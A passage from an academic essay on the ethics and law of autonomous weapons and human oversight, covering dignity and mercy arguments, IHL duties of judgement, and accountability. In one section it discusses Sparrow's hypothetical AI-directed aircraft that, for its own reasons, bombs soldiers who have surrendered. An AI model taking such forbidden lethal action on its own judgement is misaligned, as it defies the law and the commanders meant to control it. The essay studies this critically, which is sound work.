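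The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher had already made this objection in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), where he observes that every feature that makes autonomous weapons look like an offence against dignity may also be present in conventional acts of war. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes the more general point that those who want a ban have not agreed on any property that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always inconsistent with human dignity.

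Defenders can accept the comparison. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, though mainly to protect civilians. Sharkey, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, concludes that they offend against dignity but that other weapons do too. She therefore advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, and finds autonomous weapons' inability to tell civilians from combatants a more convincing reason for a ban.

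Her conclusion weakens the dignity argument for banning autonomous weapons in particular, but it does less to weaken the dignity argument for human oversight. A practice can be old and common without respecting human dignity. If a blind artillery barrage also kills people whom nobody has considered, that might be a reason to want more human judgement in the use of artillery.

Another reply is that timing matters. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, ask whether programming a system in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller complains that they never explain why the moment should matter. One fairly plain explanation is that more is known by then. When the commander launched the drone, she could say only that there would be armed soldiers in the valley. Half an hour later, anyone with a camera could see that one of them had his boots off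 and no rifle.

Another reply is to narrow the claim to weapons that target people. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British advocacy group Article 36, calls for a ban on systems that apply force to people by matching sensor data to profiles encoded in advance, though the group also wants limits on other autonomous weapons. The narrower claim does not cover the torpedo and the mine, because they kill the crew by detecting the submarine, without using a profile of a human being.

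Heller's best counterexample to this narrower claim is the "signature strike", a drone attack on unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism. Signature strikes have drawn significant ethical objections, although Heller says that states have used the weapons and tactics on his list for decades without any. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, argues that American rules allowing drone strikes on unidentified armed men linked to suspicious activity lowered the threshold for targeting and undermined the principle of distinction. So people objected to the case closest to the one the critics describe even when humans carried it out. This suggests that the critics' complaint is about killing by profile, whether a human or a machine applies the profile.

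### Whether the victim is worse off

It is also unclear how being chosen by a machine rather than a person affects the person who dies. A soldier hit by a missile from above the clouds cannot tell whether a person or a program chose him. Ulgen has cited evidence of psychological harm from drones in Yemen, but Heller points out that people were flying those drones. Heller adds that a victim might even prefer the machine, because it cannot hate him for his race or religion and he is spared the anguish of pleading with someone who could take pity but does not. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the possibility that a precise weapon that kills at once violates dignity less than the older weapons that left people to die slowly.

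Birnbacher's account of dignity supports the same conclusion. According to Sharkey, he ties dignity to a few individual rights: freedom from severe humiliation, some freedom of action, help in severe need, a minimum quality of life, and not being used merely as a means to other people's ends. He thinks combatants have a weaker complaint than civilians, since they know what war involves and may have been able to opt out, though conscripts may not have had that choice. Civilians who live under unpredictable weapons could suffer dread severe enough to violate their dignity, but missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Birnbacher also objects to the idea that humanity as a whole has dignity. Sharkey replies that the argument from dignity does not need this idea, because leaving the decision to a machine could be an affront to each person it kills.

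Defenders of the argument can say that all this concerns what victims feel, and that people can be wronged without feeling it. Suppose a judge convicts a man by tossing a coin, and the man happens to be guilty. He gets the sentence he would have received anyway, and he may never hear about the coin, but the judge has still wronged him by failing to consider his case. Asaro makes a related comparison with the courts, where justice requires someone to consider the evidence, think about other interpretations and reach an informed opinion.

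One weakness of the comparison is that a human attacker gives the soldier by the stream no hearing either. The law lets the other side kill him because he belongs to the enemy's forces. A law-abiding operator has to ask whether he does belong to them, whether he is out of the fight, and who else the missile might hurt, but not whether he in particular ought to die. Heller argues that very few soldiers in a firefight think about what it means to take a life, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Lim, who calls the battlefield arguably the worst possible place to expect such reflection. If premise 1 requires someone to have actually weighed the death, most lawful killing in war does not meet that requirement.

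Lim (2019) also objects, in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Heller similarly says that nobody can rebut the purest form of the argument, because people either accept or reject its premises, but he points out that accepting it could mean more civilian deaths. He quotes critics of these weapons who concede that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh the fact that a machine does not act for the right reasons. The 9,000 civilians spared have dignity too, so someone who would still forbid the weapon has to explain why the manner of an enemy soldier's death matters more than whether those civilians live.

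A weaker version of premise 1 would require only that someone present could have weighed the death and acted on the result. Many soldiers who never reflect on killing would meet this requirement. But the value of human oversight would then depend largely on what such a person might do differently, most obviously letting the man live.

### The mercy argument

The law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to, and soldiers sometimes hold their fire when they could lawfully shoot. A machine attacks whenever its conditions for attack are met. If machines replace soldiers, that restraint disappears, and some fighters who would have been spared will die.

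Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* discusses cases in which soldiers are reluctant to shoot an enemy who looks defenceless, whom he calls a "naked soldier". Heller retells one from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. British troops spotted a German who was so taken with the spring weather that he had not noticed he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. The case of the man by the stream is much the same, except that he is seen from the air.

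The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, argues that armies should keep a person at the point where force is delivered in order to protect "the freedom not to pull the trigger". The ICRC likewise objected in 2021 that autonomous weapons remove "the possibility for restraint". Asaro goes further, claiming that IHL itself requires combatants to apply compassion. Heller rejects this claim and seems to be right, leaving aside the disputed duty to capture. Leveringhaus himself says that sparing a legitimate target may be morally desirable but is not obligatory.

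At Anzio, the soldiers' sergeant told them they should have killed the man, who would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant because the soldiers could not know what the man would do later, and he might have gone on to murder prisoners. Heller also argues that if sparing the enemy became common, the side that did it would lose, which would be a disaster if that side was defending itself against aggression.

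Leveringhaus answers part of this. He does not think soldiers should always show mercy, for example to a militia on its way to commit a massacre, and he thinks occasional mercy is unlikely to stop an army from functioning. Heller's point about the unknown future applies to every enemy soldier, including those the law already protects, since a prisoner may escape and fight again. A person on the spot can at least tell some cases apart. The operator may know that the man by the stream belongs to a withdrawing unit, or that he is the spotter for a mortar that has been shelling a town, and she could reasonably treat the two cases differently.

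### How often soldiers show mercy

Even if mercy is valuable, it may be too rare to matter. Heller concludes that the mere possibility of a compassionate refusal is not a persuasive argument against autonomous weapons, citing Vietnam War figures indicating that about 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. But most soldiers in combat faced an enemy who was shooting back, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people fire at an unarmed man who has no idea they are there.

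Distance is a better objection. Heller argues that compassion is irrelevant to a bombardier at 25,000 feet or a crew firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away, and barely relevant to a drone operator, who sees people as little more than moving smudges on a screen. He quotes a drone pilot who compared killing to squashing an ant. Several studies have found lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone crews than among soldiers in close combat. But one study he cites found even fewer psychiatric symptoms among pilots of manned aircraft than among drone crews, and another found no relevant difference between the two groups. Physical distance may matter less than what the crew can see, since an operator who has watched a man take off his boots has seen more that could prompt mercy than a bombardier has.

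The strongest objection is that people bring fear, anger and a wish for revenge to the battlefield as well as mercy. Machines feel none of these, which even Heyns counts as an advantage. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* summarises the case of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that human combatants commit war crimes "with frightening frequency". For Arkin, a machine has to behave better than the average human soldier, but it does not have to be morally perfect. Heller adds that armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year in each of 20 places around the world. He reckons that soldiers almost certainly choose to kill more civilians than they spare out of compassion.

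Compassion also does not protect people whom soldiers kill by mistake. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan. An operator who is ready to spare the helpless may still kill a shepherd she mistakes for a soldier, because she may not realise that he is helpless.

Defenders answer that humans can refuse an order to commit a massacre, while a machine will carry it out. Heller replies that programmers could build the basic rules of IHL into the weapon, so that it would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian. Arkin proposed requiring two people's permission for any change to those rules. That would stop a single rogue officer but not a government that wanted the massacre, since the government would control both permissions. With human troops, the same government would have to find many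 people willing to kill. Heller's figures suggest that governments often do find them, so the need for willing troops is a real but weak safeguard. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes the related point that humans in the loop planned and carried out some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current conflicts, with the AI doing exactly what they asked.

Schwarz and Renic think Heller unfairly compares human soldiers, whom he treats as irredeemably flawed, with an imagined machine of perfect rationality. Heller argues the reverse, that his critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to fear and anger, and that decades of psychological research show no such person exists. Both complaints have some force, but the mercy argument assumes only that soldiers sometimes hold back when a machine would not.

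In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that his own view can be disproved. He says he will join the campaign against autonomous weapons if machines never come to comply with IHL as well as soldiers do. He says nothing could disprove his critics' view in the same way, because they treat humans as superior to machines now and forever. However, *Crimes of Dispassion* suggests where evidence for their side might lie. It takes up an older worry, found in Norbert Wiener and Günther Anders, that replacing human labour with technical systems makes killing more dispassionate and leads to more violence overall. If that is right, counting the crimes that soldiers commit in anger leaves out the deaths that follow when killing becomes quick, systematic and easy on the people who order it, and nobody has yet shown how many such deaths there would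 be.

Programmers could also write mercy into the weapon's software. An autonomous drone could have a rule against striking anyone who is unarmed and more than a certain distance from a weapon. It might even follow the rule more reliably than frightened infantry, because a machine can wait until someone threatens it. Sharkey mentions the philosopher Patrick Lin's suggestion that autonomous weapons might not need to be lethal, since they have no lives to protect and could wound instead of kill. The enemy could learn and exploit a fixed rule, and the rule would spare the mortar spotter along with the man who is withdrawing. But it would save the soldier by the stream every time. Defenders of the mercy argument therefore have to claim that human discretion does better than a good rule, not just better than a machine with no rule.

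### When software recommends the target

So far the operator has found the soldier herself. Suppose instead that an AI decision-support system finds him and proposes a strike, which she can approve or refuse. Critics claim that this dehumanises both of them, reducing him to a data point and her to a rubber stamp. The objection about the soldier comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where Rosert and Sauer object to turning the victim into "a data point in an automated killing machinery".

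Taken literally, the objection that AI reduces people to data would also apply to much older military practices. Armies described their enemies in card indexes and lists of names long before AI, and a uniform is itself a label that lets strangers kill its wearer. Software can also use data to protect people. While the operator's camera is zoomed in on the soldier, a program that scans the wider scene might detect two children coming down the path behind him and alert her in time to stop the strike. That program also turns the children into data points, but nobody would call this an insult to their dignity.

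How much the operator can see of the person matters more. If the software draws a box around the soldier on her live video, she can still see that he is barefoot and without his rifle. Those details are lost if it gives her only a line in a list, with coordinates, the word "combatant" and a score of 94%. Even if the recommendation is accurate, she cannot spare him for being unarmed and off guard, because she does not know that he is. A person can therefore approve a strike without having had the chance to show mercy.

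Heller overlooks this case in his reply to the legal scholar Marta Bo on decision-support systems. Bo had argued that such systems can hamper people's autonomy by shaping their choices, and gave Lavender and Gospel as examples. Heller agrees that Israel's use of them gives significant cause for concern, but says "enable" would be a better word than "hamper" if software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately. He treats excessive trust in machines as a problem only where their recommendations are wrong, and concludes that people should be in the loop only if the machines are untrustworthy. That follows if the operator's only task is to catch errors, but under the mercy argument she also has to decide whether to show mercy when the recommendation is correct.

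The claim about the operator's dignity is harder to assess. Heyns holds that people lose the opportunity to act as moral persons when machines make lethal decisions for them, and an operator who approves a list without the means to question it seems to be in that position. By Birnbacher's standard she has probably not lost her dignity, since nobody has humiliated her or taken away her basic freedoms. Soldiers have always done jobs that leave little room for judgement, such as loading shells, usually without knowing where they will land. But the operator's superiors may well point to her as proof that a human being considered the target, which nobody does with a loader. Ulgen argues that a simple on/off switch that triggers an attack is not adequate human control, because the person using it exercises no judgement, reasoning or discretion. The operator's loss is perhaps better described in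 those terms than as a loss of dignity.

The same systems could do a good deal for civilians if armed forces built them for that purpose. They could recognise the red cross on a roof, flag an outdated casualty estimate, or work out which homes would lose water if a strike cut a power line. Conroy thinks autonomous weapons, too, could come to comply with IHL better than people do, but she worries about the lack of investment and interest in the controls that would bring this about. She recommends up-to-date digital models of the civilian surroundings and interfaces that help decision-makers understand them. An operator with such a display would know more about the people near the stream than any crew without it. The operator would also know more about the soldier only if the designers had chosen to show his situation as well as his status.

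### How much of a duty remains

These objections defeat an absolute duty to have a person decide on each death. Such a duty would rule out barrage fire and homing torpedoes, which few of its supporters set out to ban, and it would have to hold even if machines could save thousands of civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, note that some arguments from duty support particularly restrictive interpretations of "meaningful human control". The strict reading of premise 1 supports such an interpretation, but it is also the reading that conflicts most with how people already fight.

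A duty to decide in general about a class of attacks is much easier to defend, and even Heller accepts something like it. He adopts the engineer Missy Cummings's idea of "meaningful human certification", in which people determine beforehand that a type of target is lawful and that the weapon can attack it properly. He argues that they will do this better than a crew in action because they are rested, out of danger and under less time pressure. The soldier's death then results from a human decision, which is all that the looser reading of premise 1 requires. But the people who certify the weapon can show him mercy only through a general rule, because they do not know that he will be sitting by a stream. Even among critics of the dignity argument, few support having no duty at all. Heller would take people out of the loop once the weapons perform well enough, but he would still have people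 decide what the weapons may attack.

There is room for a strong presumption in favour of a human decision, between the general duty and the absolute one. It applies where the target is a particular person and someone has a clear view of him and time to think, because a human decision then has few drawbacks and keeps open the chance that he will live. The operator is in that position, but the crew of a ship's gun with a missile seconds away is not. The presumption can give way, for example if waiting for the operator to decide would put a village at risk. The argument from mercy also depends on how people like her behave. It would be very weak if crews with a clear view almost never held their fire, or held it no more often than a drone with a rule against striking unarmed men. The argument from dignity would be unaffected, since no count of lives saved or lost could confirm or refute it.

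## Legal judgement and responsibility as reasons for human oversight

IHL requires someone to determine whether attacking the soldier by the stream is lawful, even though it does not require anyone to spare him. The ICRC bases its legal case for human oversight on that duty. A separate argument is that a person should answer for an unlawful strike, since putting a drone on trial would serve no purpose. Neither argument depends on the dignity of the person killed or the mercy of the attacker.

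### From the duty to judge to limits on the weapon

States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can comply with IHL only through what people decide and do. From this, the ICRC reasons in its position paper on autonomous weapons that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. If a machine does some of the technical work, a person must still judge whether that work is good enough for the attack to comply with the law, and remains accountable for that judgement.

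The rules on attacks also require judgements that depend on the circumstances. The ICRC says these judgements are partly a matter of values and that nobody can reduce them entirely to a quantitative formula.

The user of an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements without knowing what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen, so she has to judge every possible strike when she activates the weapon. Her assessment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and allow for any relevant change she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, but considers them all to begin at activation. To support this starting point, it cites the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

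Such an assessment is feasible only if few things can vary. A weapon that listens for one type of submarine in a small patch of sea for an hour leaves its user little to foresee. One that looks for army trucks around a city all day will come across many vehicles, some carrying civilians. The ICRC concludes that users must tightly limit the type of target, the area and the duration, and it wants states to write such limits into a treaty. It likens using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand and predict to "blind firing", which the ban on indiscriminate attacks already forbids.

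This argument does not show that a person must approve each strike, because a commander may judge a whole class of strikes in advance if the class is narrow enough for her judgement to hold for every one of them. Gun crews also rely on forecasts, and the ICRC says only that autonomous weapons create difficulties that other weapons create to a lesser degree or not at all. For example, a loitering weapon may strike hours after anyone last looked at the target area, which is much longer than a shell takes to land.

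### A surrender, a bus and a launcher

Suppose a commander activates an autonomous drone to search a stretch of road for three hours. An hour later, an enemy fighter lays down his rifle and raises his hands. The commander could foresee that someone might surrender, even if not this man, so she has to know before activating the drone whether it would detect a surrender.

The ICRC doubts that an AI-enabled weapon would recognise surrender. A man putting down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it, and the law prescribes no single way of surrendering. For example, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender might violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there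 will be no survivors.

Heller thinks machines can solve this problem. He argues that a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, and that recognising these signs means classifying what is visible. The disagreement about white flags makes that example weaker than he suggests, but raised hands are a fair example. His argument is harder to extend to the wounded, because the law protects an unconscious fighter whether or not he has signalled anything, and the drone would have to tell him apart from a man lying in ambush.

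An object's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. A city bus can become a military objective while it carries enemy soldiers to the front, and the same bus may later take families out of the town. Its shape, heat and speed are the same, so a target profile for buses would match it both times. A tank's status does not change in this way because it is military by nature. Heller notes that an army may attack a tank even while it is carrying the wounded, subject to the proportionality rule. Because of this difference, the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature.

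A better drone might detect through the windows who is on board. This check, made at the moment of attack, could well be more accurate than anything the commander concluded at nine. That possibility is a greater problem for those who want the whole legal assessment to take place at activation than for those who want someone to watch the live video. The duty to call off an attack that proves unlawful continues after launch, and the ICRC says that instructions given in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own.

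Finally, suppose the drone finds a rocket launcher with houses around it. The launcher is plainly a military objective, so only proportionality remains to be assessed. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY prosecutor gave two easy examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In most cases, the committee wrote, the attacker has to compare unlike quantities. It listed questions that the law leaves open: what values to give to military advantage and civilian harm, what to count, over what time and area, and how much danger a commander must accept for her own troops to protect civilians. It suggested that the relative values should be those of a "reasonable military commander".

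In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the ICTY defined this standard more precisely. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and the case concerned the sniping and shelling of the city's civilians. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A court therefore judges an attack by the casualties that could have been expected, and may find it lawful even if many civilians died or unlawful even if none did.

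The test establishes whose point of view matters and what that person should have known, but it does not set how many lives the destruction of a launcher can justify. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to weigh the two in the same way, and that commanders with different training and experience would not always agree in close cases. It still expected commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

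The military advantage of a strike can also change. Destroying a rocket launcher may matter a great deal on the morning of a landing but very little once the enemy has run out of rockets. Some states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, so a strike on one radar may count as part of an operation against an entire air-defence system. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes if the overall attack has defined limits. If the drone's strikes are not connected in this way, the commander must weigh each one separately.

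A programmer could give the drone a threshold, such as never striking a launcher if it estimates that the strike would kill more than two civilians. That threshold would be a human judgement about a typical launcher in typical circumstances. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and say that doing so is arguably not technically possible. That may underestimate future systems. A model trained on many commanders' decisions would not need a formula, and it might predict quite well what a reasonable commander would do. Whether a good prediction can replace the commander's own judgement is a legal and moral question that more training data would not resolve.

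A commander can avoid most of the difficulty by sending the drone only where there are no civilians, because there is then no civilian harm to weigh against the military value of destroying the launcher. The ICRC also recommends this restriction, but in a war fought in towns it would exclude many of the places where armies most want to use such weapons.

### If machines made fewer mistakes

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describe two ways of understanding IHL. On one view, the law regulates effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. On the other, it also requires people to make certain evaluations, whatever the results. They found that IHL does not specify, in general, how much human involvement compliance requires, and that states and experts disagree partly because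 they start from these different views.

Heller takes the first view. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can comply with IHL there at least as well as human soldiers, and he puts the burden of showing this on the state that wants to use it. He expects machines to reach that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but says it may take decades in close fighting in cities, or never happen. In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before these weapons complied better than soldiers ever would. By 2025 he called this possible, but not certain, in many situations.

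His main legal point is that IHL already has a "machine logic", because it sorts people into categories such as combatants and civilians, or fighting and surrendering, usually by their visible behaviour. He thinks this makes the law usable, since soldiers are very bad at reading other people's minds. He concedes that some cases call for human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns, but the ICRC's examples suggest that there are more of these than he allows. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own gain, but loses it for as long as he is directly helping the other side, even though the two thefts would look much the same on camera.

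Marta Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison Heller proposes. Statistics on human targeting errors are scarce, and a weapon's accuracy on one set of data may not carry over to a new battle. Heller replies that soldiers' performance in training may not carry over either. No exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death, while developers can test a machine in far more situations and need not recreate fear, heat or fatigue. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about testing, but it does not address the shortage of statistics on human error.

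Suppose an autonomous drone would kill half as many civilians as a human crew. If humanity in war means less suffering, using the drone seems more humane. The case for human judgement then cannot rest on a general assumption that people have better judgement.

However, the law requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, not just to match soldiers' average performance. If supervising the drone is practicable and would reduce civilian deaths, a force cannot justify leaving the supervisor out by showing that the drone alone performs as well as ordinary soldiers. The ICRC similarly argues that an army that chooses a weapon too fast for anyone to interrupt cannot plead that intervention was impossible if another available weapon would have allowed it. But if waiting for a person's approval gets more civilians killed, the duty of precaution may favour removing that step. Under Heller's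 argument, the right amount of human involvement therefore depends on the situation, and a person still has to decide which situation the force is in.

### Which part of the argument will last

The ICRC combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, about technology, is that autonomous weapons cannot reliably interpret context or resolve ambiguous gestures, and that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender. If this is the reason for human oversight, it weakens as the weapons improve. The claim may already be out of date for some simple tasks, and a future drone might well distinguish raised hands from a raised rifle more reliably than a frightened young soldier.

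The other claim is that people must determine whether an attack is lawful because IHL binds people, and they cannot hand that determination to a machine however well it performs. Similarly, a judge who simply read out a verdict predicted by software would not have decided the case, even if the software's predictions were perfect. The treaty text gives this claim some support but does not settle it. Article 57 expressly addresses some precautions to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", but no article forbids them to rely on a machine's assessment.

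The lasting version also allows a person to exercise judgement without examining each target. The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks if a person judges their work to be sufficient. A commander might know that a drone recognised surrendering soldiers in 999 of 1,000 realistic trials, and that conditions on the road are similar. If she then decides to activate it, she has exercised judgement about surrender without looking at any particular soldier. As machines improve, a person could responsibly judge larger classes of strikes at once, so the limits on area and time could loosen.

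Proportionality is harder to delegate, even to a very capable machine. Whether a man has raised his hands is a fact that the drone can get right or wrong, but someone has to be accountable for choosing how many civilian deaths would be excessive in a strike on one launcher. A commander can make this choice in advance if the strikes are similar and the military situation is unlikely to change before they happen. If she sends the drone out for a month with a fixed threshold, it will keep applying her original judgement even though the military situation may have changed.

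The technological version of the argument supports having a person look at the actual target only while people do this better than machines or add something to what machines do. The version based on duty applies however well machines perform. It requires that a person understand the weapon and the area well enough to judge what she is activating, and that she remain accountable for that judgement.

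### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known philosophical argument against autonomous weapons concerns accountability. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when the AI does it.

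Sparrow considers the programmers first. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, they built it to learn and make its own choices, so at some point they could neither predict nor control what it did. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for shells that land off target. But he thinks that if the machine really chooses its own targets, blaming the officer holds her responsible for a decision she did not make. He also argues that the machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer in a way that moves us, and he doubts that any machine will.

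Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He calls this a minimal form of respect for the enemy, and says that relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why. In his view, an army that uses autonomous weapons would wrong either its victims, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or its own officer, if she is punished for something she could not control. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be fully responsible for what they do.

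Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that this idea is incoherent, because if the machine truly decides, it should bear the responsibility, and if it does not, people remain responsible. Sparrow's best answer is the example of child soldiers, who seem to make decisions for which we do not fully blame them. But he accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument does not apply to a munition that matches radar signals to a stored profile. It applies more closely to weapons that use learning systems to produce plans their users did not foresee.

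### What the law can already punish

Criminal law has its own gap, whether or not machines decide anything. A war crime normally requires a mental element, such as intent or knowledge, which a machine does not have in the legal sense. So if an AI-enabled drone kills a busload of civilians, a prosecutor has to find that mental element in a person.

Responsibility is easy to assign when a commander activates a drone to kill civilians, because she has simply used it as a weapon. In Galić, the judges held that a person can also attack civilians "wilfully" through recklessness, by accepting the possibility of hitting them without being certain of it. A commander who knows that her drone cannot tell military buses from civilian ones, and sends it over a busy road anyway, seems to fit that description. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) is more demanding, because it requires both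 intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise.

The judges in Galić also held that negligence is not enough. If the commander carelessly misread the manual and never thought about civilian buses, she has probably not committed this crime, although the attack may still have violated IHL. If she made every reasonable check and the drone failed in a way that nobody expected, there may be no one to blame. Neither result is unique to AI, because crews using ordinary bombs also make careless mistakes and have accidents. But autonomous weapons could make such cases more common, because the less predictable a weapon is, the more deaths its users can honestly say they did not foresee.

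Command responsibility, a possible remedy, makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes when she knew, or had sufficient reason to know, about them. One difficulty is that the doctrine presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, which the drone cannot do. The knowledge requirement is another. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on cyber weapons, note that the ICTY's appeal judges rejected a negligence standard in the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić. A superior had to have information that put him on notice of crimes, and knowing of some risk, "however low", was not enough. A general awareness that a system might do harm would probably fail that test. The ICC's statute is broader because it covers military commanders who "should have known". But a commander may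 have no warning before a weapon that acts within seconds does harm.

Assaad and Dorsey write that command responsibility persists however autonomous a weapon is. They are right that commanders keep their legal duties, but this does not mean that a court could convict a commander each time the weapon kills unlawfully.

The state's responsibility is easier to establish. A state answers for the conduct of its own organs, including its armed forces, so Malik and colleagues argue that it makes no difference who or what carried out the act. They think lawyers who rely on the rules for outside groups make a state's responsibility needlessly hard to prove. Under those rules, the ICJ found that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, did not make a state responsible for what the group did. The scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states responsible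 for the harm their autonomous weapons cause even when no individual is guilty.

Unforeseen harm may also be less of a defence in civil law than in criminal law. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, to be liable, a person has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. On that reasoning, a state that deploys a weapon known to behave unpredictably cannot plead that it did not foresee the particular behaviour.

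State responsibility could give the victims' families compensation and an official admission. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the decision. It also does not guarantee openness. Malik and colleagues point out that a state can establish internally who authorised an operation without telling its parliament or public.

### The person who activates the weapon

The simplest reply to Sparrow is that whoever activates the weapon is responsible for what it does. *Warfare* (2026) says that the person who chose to use the system may be a better candidate for blame than the tool, although blaming that person for unpredictable actions can seem unfair. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* notes that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong, and has doctrines that could fill such gaps. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*,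 places responsibility across the whole chain of command. Armies already divide responsibility between those who set the rules, those who supply the weapon and those who use it, so no one person has to be blamed for everything.

Some philosophers have suggested that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That would give the victims' relatives an identifiable person to hold responsible. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, and a criminal court could not convict the officer on the basis of that promise.

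*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) makes a more substantial proposal. Commanders would work extensively with a weapon in training and simulation, then write an "advance control directive" for it before an operation. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. The simulation would slow down fast systems so that people could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones so that nobody lost concentration. An officer who had done this would understand much better what she was activating, and it would be fairer to hold her to account. Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, so some of Sparrow's gap would remain.

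Devitt's account of moral responsibility also applies to the officer who approves targets that software has nominated. On this account, a person is responsible for a decision if she makes it freely, has the necessary knowledge and ability, and can reasonably foresee the consequences. The officer looking at the label "rocket launcher" and a set of coordinates makes a decision, but if the image is two days old and the screen does not show its date, she lacks the knowledge she needs to be fully responsible for it.

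Sparrow argues that human approval does not remove the problem of responsibility when the person relies crucially on the AI's own decisions. He gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the icons are wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, describes the same concern about teams of people and AI, where dividing the work can hide who was responsible for what.

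If the warehouse turned out to hold only families, a court might well acquit the officer. Under Galić, the prosecution in a case of doubt must show that a reasonable person in her circumstances could not have believed that she was attacking combatants. Her lawyer would argue that the system had identified a launcher and its crew, that it was usually right, and that she had 30 seconds. Her defence would be weaker if she knew that one nomination in ten was wrong and had approved a whole page without opening any of the files, because that begins to look like recklessness.

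Her superiors may be more at fault than she is. They chose the software, decided what the screen would show and set the number of targets per hour. Schulzke's approach allows a military inquiry to trace the failure to them. Prosecutors would find it harder, because they must show that at least one person had the required state of mind, and minor carelessness by several people does not make any one of them reckless. Similarly, the committee on NATO's bombing read the passage in Kupreškić on repeated strikes narrowly, and held that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them.

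A nominal approver therefore closes the responsibility gap only formally. If the court acquits her and cannot hold her superiors responsible, no individual is held responsible for the deaths. If it convicts her, she is punished for a judgement she had no means to make, which is the injustice that Sparrow feared for the officer who launched the aircraft in his example. It is fair to hold her responsible for the strike only if she was in a position to judge it. Otherwise, the responsibility belongs to the superiors who put her in that role.

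## The standards states have set for human judgement and control

An officer who approves targets from a list can judge a strike only if her superiors give her the information, time and authority she needs. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to turn that idea into a standard for all armed forces, and much of the argument has been about wording. Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control" over weapons. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Diplomats at the UN weapons talks in Geneva worked for a time with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These phrases place duties on different people, and only "meaningful human control" is meant as a test of whether anyone may use a weapon at all.

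### Three formulas

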